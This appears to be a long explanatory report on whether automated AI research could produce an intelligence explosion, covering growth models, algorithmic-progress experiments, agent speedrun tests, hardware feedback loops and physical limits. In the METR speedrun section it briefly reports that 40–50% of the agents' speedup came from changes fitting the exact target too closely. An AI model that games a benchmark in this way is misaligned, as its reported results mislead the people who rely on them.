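Cunningham and colleagues measure how strong the loop is now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI, examines whether recent rates of progress would eventually be enough for acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. The model counts doing a task better as greater efficiency, treating one excellent result as equal to several adequate ones.

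Progress must be fast enough in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still have to do limit research output. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited AI labor on half of the tasks would raise research output only about sixfold. If people had to do a tenth of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same chips must be spread over more tasks, and the supply of AI labor does not grow.

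Each condition requires a ratio above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides growth in efficiency by growth in research staff and gets 1.07. For capability, the ratio is 3.45, which is the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

No complete list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so the capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. He uses the time that skilled people took on METR's test tasks to gauge how much research work consists of long tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work it could not yet do.

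That 60% depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months. If the estimate includes all tasks longer than one hour, AI takes over about 30% of the remaining work with each doubling, and the capability ratio falls to about 1.4. This is still above 1, but by much less than in the central estimate.

A slightly lower efficiency estimate would bring the ratio of 1.07 below 1. The estimate combines growth rates from four sources: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year in logarithmic units, where 0.69 is a doubling. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the highest, which comes from the falling price of running open models, because his model requires inference efficiency. Equal weights would lower the ratio to 0.92. Including experimental compute in research effort, which raises the growth rate of research effort to about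 1.15 a year, would instead lower the ratio to 0.80.

To allow for these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulated cases above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both conditions met | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of combinations that lead to a software intelligence explosion, and it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose. He stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency is usually the tighter constraint, with the lower ratio in 80% of cases. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

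The model includes compute for inference but not for training or experiments, so it does not test whether a shortage of chips for either would stop the acceleration. The favorable cases (49%) all assume that it would not. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate for frontier experiments is right, the acceleration would reach a limit in many of those cases.

### Data that could separate the estimates

| Study | Compute in the model | Result | Acceleration requires |
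|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu | Research compute, or frontier experiments | σ of 2.58, or about 0 | σ of at least 1, and high enough returns to research |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training, experimental and inference | Loop strength of about 0.56 | Loop strength above 1 |
| Tadepalli | Inference | Ratios of 3.45 and 1.07 | Both ratios above 1 |

Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is too weak, while Tadepalli's central estimates just meet his conditions. Their estimates of the return to research, 1 and 1.07, are almost the same, but they differ on how much a gain in software increases research effort. In Tadepalli's model, once AI does nearly all of the research, doubling efficiency doubles the effort. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency today raises effort by a little under 50%. Both could be right if the loop is weak now and gets stronger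 as AI takes over more of the work.

Better measurements of how software progress responds to research effort would help with both. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on each research input and the training compute of models released since 2024. The training compute would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and a large and rising share of spending on inference would suggest that the loop is approaching the threshold. For Tadepalli's efficiency condition, the most useful figure would be the compute that frontier models need to reach a fixed level of performance, since his main source covers only open models over about a year and a half.

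Neither set of figures is enough to determine whether experiments are a bottleneck. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. If labor and compute have equal weights, doubling labor alone would raise research output by about 47% if σ is 2.58, and by almost nothing if σ is near zero, so such a test could distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Distinguishing a σ just below 1 from a σ of exactly 1 would require a far larger increase in labor, which companies could probably afford only by using AI researchers instead of people.

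## Experiments on where gains in algorithms come from

The calibrations in the previous section depend on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer it from the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. Suppose an old language model would have needed 12 times its training compute to match a new one, but the new one used only four times as much compute as the old one. Researchers credit the remaining factor of three to algorithms, although it also includes the effects of better training data and closer tuning to the benchmarks.

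*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency nearly tripled each year. The paper also found that growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than algorithms did.

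Later estimates are mostly higher and no more certain. Anson Ho collected them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and their central values range from three to 20 times a year. His best guess is about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. His 2024 model assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. According to Ho, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

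Such statistics do not show which inventions produced the gains. If algorithms became ten times as efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient. Ho finds that hard to believe, because the two designs are not very different.

### Old parts in new models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the gains by putting old components back into a modern model, one at a time. They used a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million adjustable values. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error in predicting text.

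| Modern choice and the one it replaced | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each processing step, not after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting the model's values, instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original method | 1.44 times |
| A newer formula (SwiGLU) for the response of each unit | 1.17 times |
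| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 times |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they achieved less than the separate results suggest. Multiplying the individual gains implied that a Transformer with four old components would need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. An old component may reduce efficiency more in a modern model than in a model of its own era, so studies of single inventions can overstate their combined effect.

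The large gains came from a comparison with the LSTM, the type of network that the Transformer replaced after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million adjustable values for the Transformer, and fitted this formula to the results:

error − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the error that would remain even with a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Cutting the avoidable error by 10% therefore takes 3.1 times as much compute with the Transformer and 4.8 times as much with the LSTM, so the Transformer's compute advantage grows by about half with each such cut. In the experiments, this advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one. The Transformer with old components had an α of 0.089, close to the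 modern value, so the later changes helped about equally at every size tested.

A second gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, others showed that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from published formulas and did not test it.

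They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the new division of compute 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold since 2012, or a factor of 2.1 per year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total is about 20-fold over the same period, or a factor of 1.3 per year.

The total for 2023 is very uncertain because it is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even if the curves keep their measured values at 10^16 FLOP. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs, which have been studied far less at large scale than Transformers. The split is more robust than the total, since the two gains that depend on scale made up most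 of the progress in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

### Software gains that need growing hardware

If an invention improves efficiency more at larger scale, algorithms can seem to improve long after the research is finished. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts method, which activates only part of the model for each word. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, but this rise comes entirely from more compute, because they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

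Gundlach and colleagues' results are a problem for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which compute stays fixed. If companies had had the compute of 2023 in 2017, the Transformer would have brought its 352-fold gain at once. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the discoveries of the next six years would then have added a factor of 3.7 × 2.6, or about ten. That is roughly 1.5 times a year, far below the threefold annual growth that many calibrations assume, although it leaves out better data and improvements made after the initial training.

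This is another reason to think that estimates of r, the returns to software research, are too high. But Ho notes that many of these estimates may also err in the other direction, because they assume threefold growth in efficiency when the true rate may be nearer tenfold. On balance, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such algorithms could support an argument for or against an explosion. One argument in favor is that today's stock of chips is already enormous. Even if it stopped growing, a new architecture that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM would deliver its full large-scale gain immediately. For progress to accelerate, though, researchers would have to keep finding such architectures, and Gundlach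 and colleagues list only one.

Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because those runs kept growing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, expects that if chips were scarce, researchers would run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner and shift toward innovations that need less compute. Ho is more doubtful, because somebody would probably have found large gains at constant scale already if they were easy to find. University groups and small companies have had good reason to look, because they could never afford the largest runs. The 20-fold gain at small scale includes gains from any of their published methods that Gundlach and colleagues covered. Still, these groups' results are weak evidence of what millions of automated researchers might find.

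### The compute behind past discoveries

Fixed hardware could also slow the discovery of new methods if researchers need large experiments to find them. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined 36 innovations in the initial training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated how much compute the experiments in the original paper used and how powerful their hardware was.

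Many of the innovations needed little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, less than a ten-millionth of the compute that later trained Grok 4. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for brief tests. Barnett calculated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if every project had been limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips.

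But compute requirements are rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval: 1.9 to 3.4). If this continued until 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP. That is still a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could run many such projects for some time. Researchers may also have used more compute simply because they had it.

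These figures leave out much of the cost. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and researchers often have to test a method again at larger scale before a company will rely on it. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

The Transformer suggests that small experiments can be enough to show that an algorithm is better. It was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest comparison that Gundlach and colleagues report, so researchers could see the improvement even if they could not see how much larger it would become. However, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, methods that work only in large models would be hard to discover with little compute, so a list of past successes probably contains too few of them.

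### Better data or better algorithms

Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that the Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included vast amounts of synthetic data (text generated by AI systems), much of it mathematics, code and questions close to those in the benchmarks. This is his judgment from experience, and he proposes testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

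Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published model design and one public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the models learned from different texts, Patel and Han compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

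| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data only | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Newer model design only | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

Data contributed more than three times as much as model design. If the two gains multiplied, the total would be 44-fold, but the newest design trained on the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 combination. Gundlach and colleagues' components also produced a smaller combined gain than their separate gains suggest.

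The newer collections are much larger and more carefully filtered. The 2019 collection contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The makers of the 2025 collection trained a program to predict which texts would improve a model. Such filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. A company that filters too strictly also has to repeat the same texts many times, which helps less than new text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. Data may therefore explain less of the gains at the frontier than in Patel and Han's small models.

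Many changes to model designs since 2019 were meant to keep large training runs stable or fit them into memory. The experiment could not measure this benefit, because these changes help little at 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han suggest that better designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable.

The experiments did not test synthetic data. Much of the evidence on synthetic data comes from distillation, where a small model learns from the output of a large one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of capability, which is different from reaching a new one.

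Cunningham and colleagues report that Ho and colleagues found most algorithmic progress to be "data-augmenting", meaning that models learned more from the same amount of text, and that data might therefore not become a bottleneck. Ho now calls this weak evidence because the confidence intervals were very wide and small changes to the method sometimes reversed the result. He adds that the finding also fits Millidge's view. A model can learn more per word because of a better algorithm or better text, and the statistics cannot be used to tell which.

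The difference matters if hardware stops growing. Choosing better text from the existing web needs no new chips except for testing, and Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do much of this work by trial and error. But the web is finite, and most of the collections Patel and Han tested come from the same web archive. Examples written by doctors, lawyers and other experts need human labor, which would not speed up with the software. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI systems need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such limits would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

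### AI agents with a fixed budget

Another kind of experiment gives an AI agent a budget and some training code and measures how much the agent improves the code. METR (2026) did this in July with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

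METR first estimated how much human labor progress takes. Two leading contestants recalled how long they had spent on six of their records, and an AI judge estimated the effort behind the others. METR's estimate was roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% cut in training time. This figure is uncertain because the judge's estimates agreed only weakly with the contestants' own.

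The cost of each further 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This implies a β near zero in the Jones equation, meaning that ideas did not become noticeably harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The earliest improvements had cost only about $200 per 1%, because contestants mostly borrowed known techniques.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of the chips, to improve on a record from March 2026. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the researchers only on budgets smaller than that.

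| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. Their apparent gains came from random variation in training time and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. METR estimated that $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%. The contest's maintainer would also have rejected changes that accounted for 40–50% of the agents' speedup, largely because they fit the exact target too closely.

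Returns diminished much faster for the agents than for people. The better models kept improving as they spent thousands of dollars, but each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain, so each additional dollar brought a smaller gain. METR reports the same pattern in earlier benchmarks, where agents outperformed people when budgets were small but fell behind them when budgets were large.

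More chips would probably not have helped the agents much. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and as much as $9,000 in one run. The two human contestants each spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents mostly adjusted numerical settings (GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants), while people more often changed the design of the model or the system. METR thinks more economical experiments would cut costs without raising the agents' best result by much.

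Newer models may already do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest to improve the optimizer, the part of the code that adjusts a model's values. On the company's scale, the best run by Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the target, compared with 54% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 82% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had closed about 41% after 24 hours and took up to another week to double that, so its returns also diminished, but far less abruptly. The comparison between models is rough because it uses each model's best run and the runs differed in length.

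The contest model has only 124 million adjustable values, and in an April note METR (2026) warned that training it is probably very different from training models with more than 100 billion. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* adds that the speedrun misses gains that depend on scale, which mattered most in Gundlach and colleagues' work. Some discoveries do carry over, such as Muon, an optimizer invented for NanoGPT that is now widely used.

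### Experiments that vary labor and compute

None of these experiments varied labor and compute separately. Patel and Han varied the algorithms and data, as did Gundlach and colleagues. METR varied total spending and let the agents decide how to use it. Resolving the argument over bottlenecks requires a randomized test like the one Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

Ho and Whitfill call for experiments of this kind because past data cannot separate the effects of labor and compute. Companies have usually added staff and chips together, and within a company the most promising projects tend to get more of both. Assigning chips to teams at random would remove this correlation. If ten teams worked with their usual chips and ten similar teams with a quarter as many, the difference in their progress would show how much compute matters when labor stays the same.

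AI companies could run such a trial, but it would mean holding back some of their own research. Nobody seems to have published one. Cunningham and colleagues made their proposal only in September 2026, and Ho lists progress under a shortage of compute among the open questions.

AI agents could make a small version much cheaper, because copies of one model start out with identical abilities. METR accidentally came close to running such an experiment. It gave each agent eight chips in earlier runs, then raised the number to 32 and let the agents run experiments in parallel. After the change, the agents spent money on their own thinking at about twice the rate, and their experiments seemed slightly more ambitious. But METR changed two things at once and describes these observations as anecdotal. A proper trial would give every copy the same budget for thinking and a randomly chosen number of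 chips. It could estimate σ between labor and compute for a small training task, but σ might be quite different for experiments near the size of a frontier training run.

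## Growth models in which the hardware grows too

A software loop too weak to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips might accelerate if AI systems also improved the hardware. They could help design chips and, with robots, help build the factories that make them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, which work through better software, better chip technology and more chip production.

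### The loops and their delays

| Loop | Delay per cycle | Physical steps | Room to raise effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 3 months | Training a new model on existing chips | 10^12-fold |
| Better chip technology | Many months | Adapting factories, then printing enough new chips | 10^6-fold |
| More chip production | Years | Mining, transport, making equipment, building factories | 10^5-fold on Earth, and another 10^9-fold with all of the sun's energy |

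The last column contains very rough estimates. If capability keeps responding to effective compute as it has in the past, the software loop could produce about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and chip technology could add two more.

The software loop uses existing chips, so its main delay is the time it takes to train a new model. Some gains come sooner, since developers can fine-tune a finished model within days. To estimate the room for progress, Forethought assumes that the first AI as capable as the best human experts will take 10^29 FLOP to train, 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses to learn. It then guesses that algorithms could surpass the brain by another factor of ten million.

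Better chip technology lets each chip do more calculation without adding factories. A factory can often start printing a new design at once, but better machines for printing the circuits take longer because somebody has to build and install them. The new chips then have to replace the old ones. If factories could replace a quarter of the world's AI chips each year, a design that was twice as fast would raise total computing capacity by 25% in the first year, and the full doubling would take four years.

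Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than software research. Much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice in companies that do not build AI, and many experiments must be physical. AI would take over chip production last, since production involves a wide range of manual work and progress in robotics has been slow.

Robots that could build everything they need, including more robots, could still produce ordinary exponential growth rather than an explosion. If a set of robots and factories takes two years to build an equal set, capacity doubles every two years. Growth speeds up if the robots also find better ways to build, and slows down if raw materials become harder to extract. Forethought thinks better methods are likely and notes that innovation has historically more than made up for scarce materials. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automated production would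 raise economic growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone, so factories matter more here than in most accounts of an intelligence explosion.

Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war, Forethought estimates a 50% chance that progress would accelerate with the software loop alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three loops. These estimates are judgments, but the history of chips gives some support to the higher figures. Each doubling of chip density took about 16% more work than the one before. If AI systems running on the chips did all the research, each doubling in chip performance would double the workforce, and the next doubling would take only about 58% as long (1.16 ÷ 2). This calculation ignores laboratory equipment, experiments and the time needed to replace old chips, all of which would reduce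 the speedup.

The delays might shrink as technology improves. Forethought speculates that effective compute could eventually double every day, and notes that fruit flies can double their numbers, brains included, within days. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs, and Forethought offers the example as a theoretical limit, not a forecast. The example is little evidence of how soon anyone could build a chip factory in less than a year.

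### Davidson's model of 2023

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) built an early formal model of progress in software and hardware together. He extended Cotra's biological anchors by letting AI contribute to research before it reaches human level. He mainly asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organizations could do it within a year.

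The model measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

In Davidson's central case, training AI that can do 20% of the tasks takes 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training AI that can do all of them takes 10^36. The gap is a factor of 10,000, although he thought anything from ten to 100 million was plausible. The evidence for this number is thin. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a gap of about 100, while differences between easy and hard benchmarks for language models suggested more than 10,000.

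At each step, the simulation uses effective compute to determine what share of tasks AI can do. AI then adds to research on software and chips, and to the output of the whole economy. Part of the extra output pays for more chips and larger training runs, which let AI do more tasks in the next step. Human investment also starts growing faster once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, because by then companies and governments recognize AI's value.

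| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation without help from AI | 8 |
| Full model without help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with help from AI | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with varied assumptions | 3 |

Help from AI therefore made the transition about 2.5 times as fast. The median simulated transition was shorter still, partly because some simulations assume that research is easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the simulated transitions took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5 years. Many of the shortest needed little new hardware, because a company can cross much of a small gap by using a larger share of the world's existing chips for one training run.

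The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors gave with the same training requirements. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson explains that if full automation is equally difficult, a shorter transition delays it, because AI starts to help with research later. In his model, shortening the transition by two years delays full automation by about three years.

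Later data have greatly changed some of the inputs. Davidson cautiously assumed that software efficiency would double every two and a half years, but in most later estimates it at least triples every year. He expected human investment alone to raise effective compute between 2.5-fold and fivefold a year, but on Alexander's figures it has grown 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes just under four years, about half as long as in Davidson's simple calculation. This faster growth is also why the model gave a date of 2030 when John Crox ran it with newer figures.

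His estimates of the returns to research have held up better. He used about 1.25 for software and 5 for hardware, and Forethought's 2025 figures are 1.2 and about 5. Nobody has measured the gap itself, and it may be the most important number in the model.

### When weak loops combine

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived a general condition for acceleration when research in one sector helps research in others. Feedback loops that are each too weak to produce acceleration alone can meet the condition together, as a made-up example with two sectors shows.

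Suppose AI does all software research, where returns are 0.6. Doubling AI labor then eventually brings 0.6 doublings in software efficiency. In chip research, returns are 5 but AI does only a tenth of the work, so doubling AI labor brings 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 doublings in chip performance. Either kind of progress lets the same number of chips run more AI researchers. The table starts with one doubling of AI labor and lists the further doublings in each round.

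| Round | Software loop only | Chip loop only | Both loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2.36 |
| All rounds | 2.5 | 2 | no limit |

Either loop alone fades out after adding about one doubling. Their combined strength is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so with both loops running, each round brings more progress than the last.

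The table treats all rounds as equally long, but new software arrives much sooner than new chips. If the software loop runs its full course between chip generations, each doubling in chip performance leads to 2.5 doublings in AI labor, which produce 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 doublings in chip performance in the next generation. Progress therefore accelerates, but how quickly depends on the length of a generation. If a generation takes two years, the number of doublings per generation itself doubles about every six years.

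In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, progress needs all three feedback loops and starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024. In its "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst and then slows, and chips and factories drive further progress years later. In its "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold, which could shorten the delays in the hardware loops before the software loop reaches its limits.

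Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and more computing. Using historical estimates of the returns to research, they calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would double the steady rate of growth. Automating a task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production, because returns to hardware research have diminished so slowly. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

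The 13% figure is surprisingly low, and it should not be read as a forecast. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks done by people and those done by AI, so the tasks left to people never cap output. An economy just past the threshold could also take many decades to reach a singularity. The high returns in hardware research come from periods when spending on equipment grew along with the number of researchers, and Forethought expects lower returns if thinking increases but equipment spending does not.

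The speed of the economic loop depends on how fast investors can turn money into computing capacity. *GATE* represents this limit as an adjustment cost, which makes it more expensive to expand the stock of chips quickly than gradually. Users can also add uncertainty about whether more compute will automate more work, which would tend to reduce investment, or assume that investors ignore the benefits of their research to others. But an imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, so *GATE* is better suited to finding how much hardware would be worth buying than to predicting what companies will buy. It also treats better algorithms as equally useful at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict.

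### The tasks that AI cannot do

Aghion, Jones and Jones's warning that growth may be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve applies to all these loops. Davidson's 2023 model gives a simple way to see how much the remaining tasks matter. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, the people who did them can move to the others, so output rises by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − x), as long as AI does its tasks at least as well as they did. With unlimited AI labor and Davidson's preferred elasticity of 0.67, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3. The same formulas apply to research.

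| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest increase in output | Increase with unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Increasing the share of automated tasks from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling a thousandfold, while automating the first half of the tasks raises it only eightfold. An AI that can do most of a chip engineer's job may therefore speed up chip design much less than one that can do nearly all of it.

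Physical capital, such as machines and buildings, is another limit. Davidson guessed that if AI could do all cognitive work but the stock of physical capital stayed the same, even unlimited AI labor would raise world output only about sixfold, though it would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. He called these wild guesses, but they illustrate how chip research could progress very fast while the economy is slow to build factories for the new designs.

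The main criticism of the 13% threshold is that adding AI labor has less and less effect as it becomes plentiful, which Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call "endogenous dampening". In the two-sector example, each doubling of AI labor raised the effort in chip research by a tenth of a doubling, however much AI labor there already was. With an elasticity of 0.67, the effect would fall to about a hundredth of a doubling once AI labor had grown 100-fold. The chip loop's strength would drop from 0.5 to about 0.06, and the combined strength of the two loops would fall to 0.66, well below the threshold.

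Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important but reply that AI could keep taking over new tasks fast enough to make up for them. In the example, AI would have to do about a third of chip research, instead of a tenth, to restore the chip loop to its original strength. The reply is mathematically sound, but it means that a single share such as 13% cannot determine whether growth explodes. The result also depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, which in chip research include running experiments and operating machinery.

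### The physical ceiling

Physics limits all the hardware loops. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k · T · ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 low-precision FLOP per second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. That is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a single bit, but one operation erases many bits. If it has to erase between 100 and 1,000, the chip uses between 240,000 and 2.4 million times the minimum energy. Forethought's estimate is similar, at about a million times. Forethought expects only about a 100-fold improvement from the present approach to chipmaking, which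 makes that the more practical limit. Closing the rest of the gap would require new kinds of devices. In theory, reversible computing could reduce energy use even further because it avoids erasing information.

The limit on speed is much further away. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd used quantum mechanics to calculate that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, roughly 10^35 times as many as an H100. A computer that reached this limit would have to turn all its mass into energy, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. The result rules out infinite computing power, but engineers could not get close to the limit.

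Distant limits have little effect on progress in the next few years. Calculation per watt in the largest AI data centers has recently grown about 1.4-fold a year. At that pace, a 100-fold improvement would take about 14 years and a millionfold improvement about 41. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would take about 21 years to use up the 10^11-fold room that Forethought estimates for better chips and more production on Earth combined. Even a thousandfold error in that estimate would change the date by only six years.

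If progress accelerates, the ceiling matters sooner, and a higher ceiling leaves more time for progress to speed up. But a higher ceiling cannot shorten the early delays. If a chip factory takes three years to build and work starts in late 2026, it will add no computing capacity before late 2029, however far its chips are from Landauer's limit.

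## Moving data between chips and between data centers

Adding chips speeds up a training run only if the chips can exchange data. A frontier model is too large for one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of it and passes its results to the others. Companies also train many copies of the model side by side, each on different text. Each copy calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters (its adjustable values) that would reduce its errors. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same update, because otherwise they would become different models.

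Suppose two data centers each train a copy of a model with a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a gradient contains 16 trillion bits, so sending it over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. The table is for a training run of a million steps of five seconds each, with the chips idle during every exchange.

| Exchange of data | Share of time spent calculating | Length of the run |
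|---|---|---|
| Instant | 100% | 58 days |
| At every step | 3% | 5.2 years |
| Once in 500 steps | 94% | 62 days |

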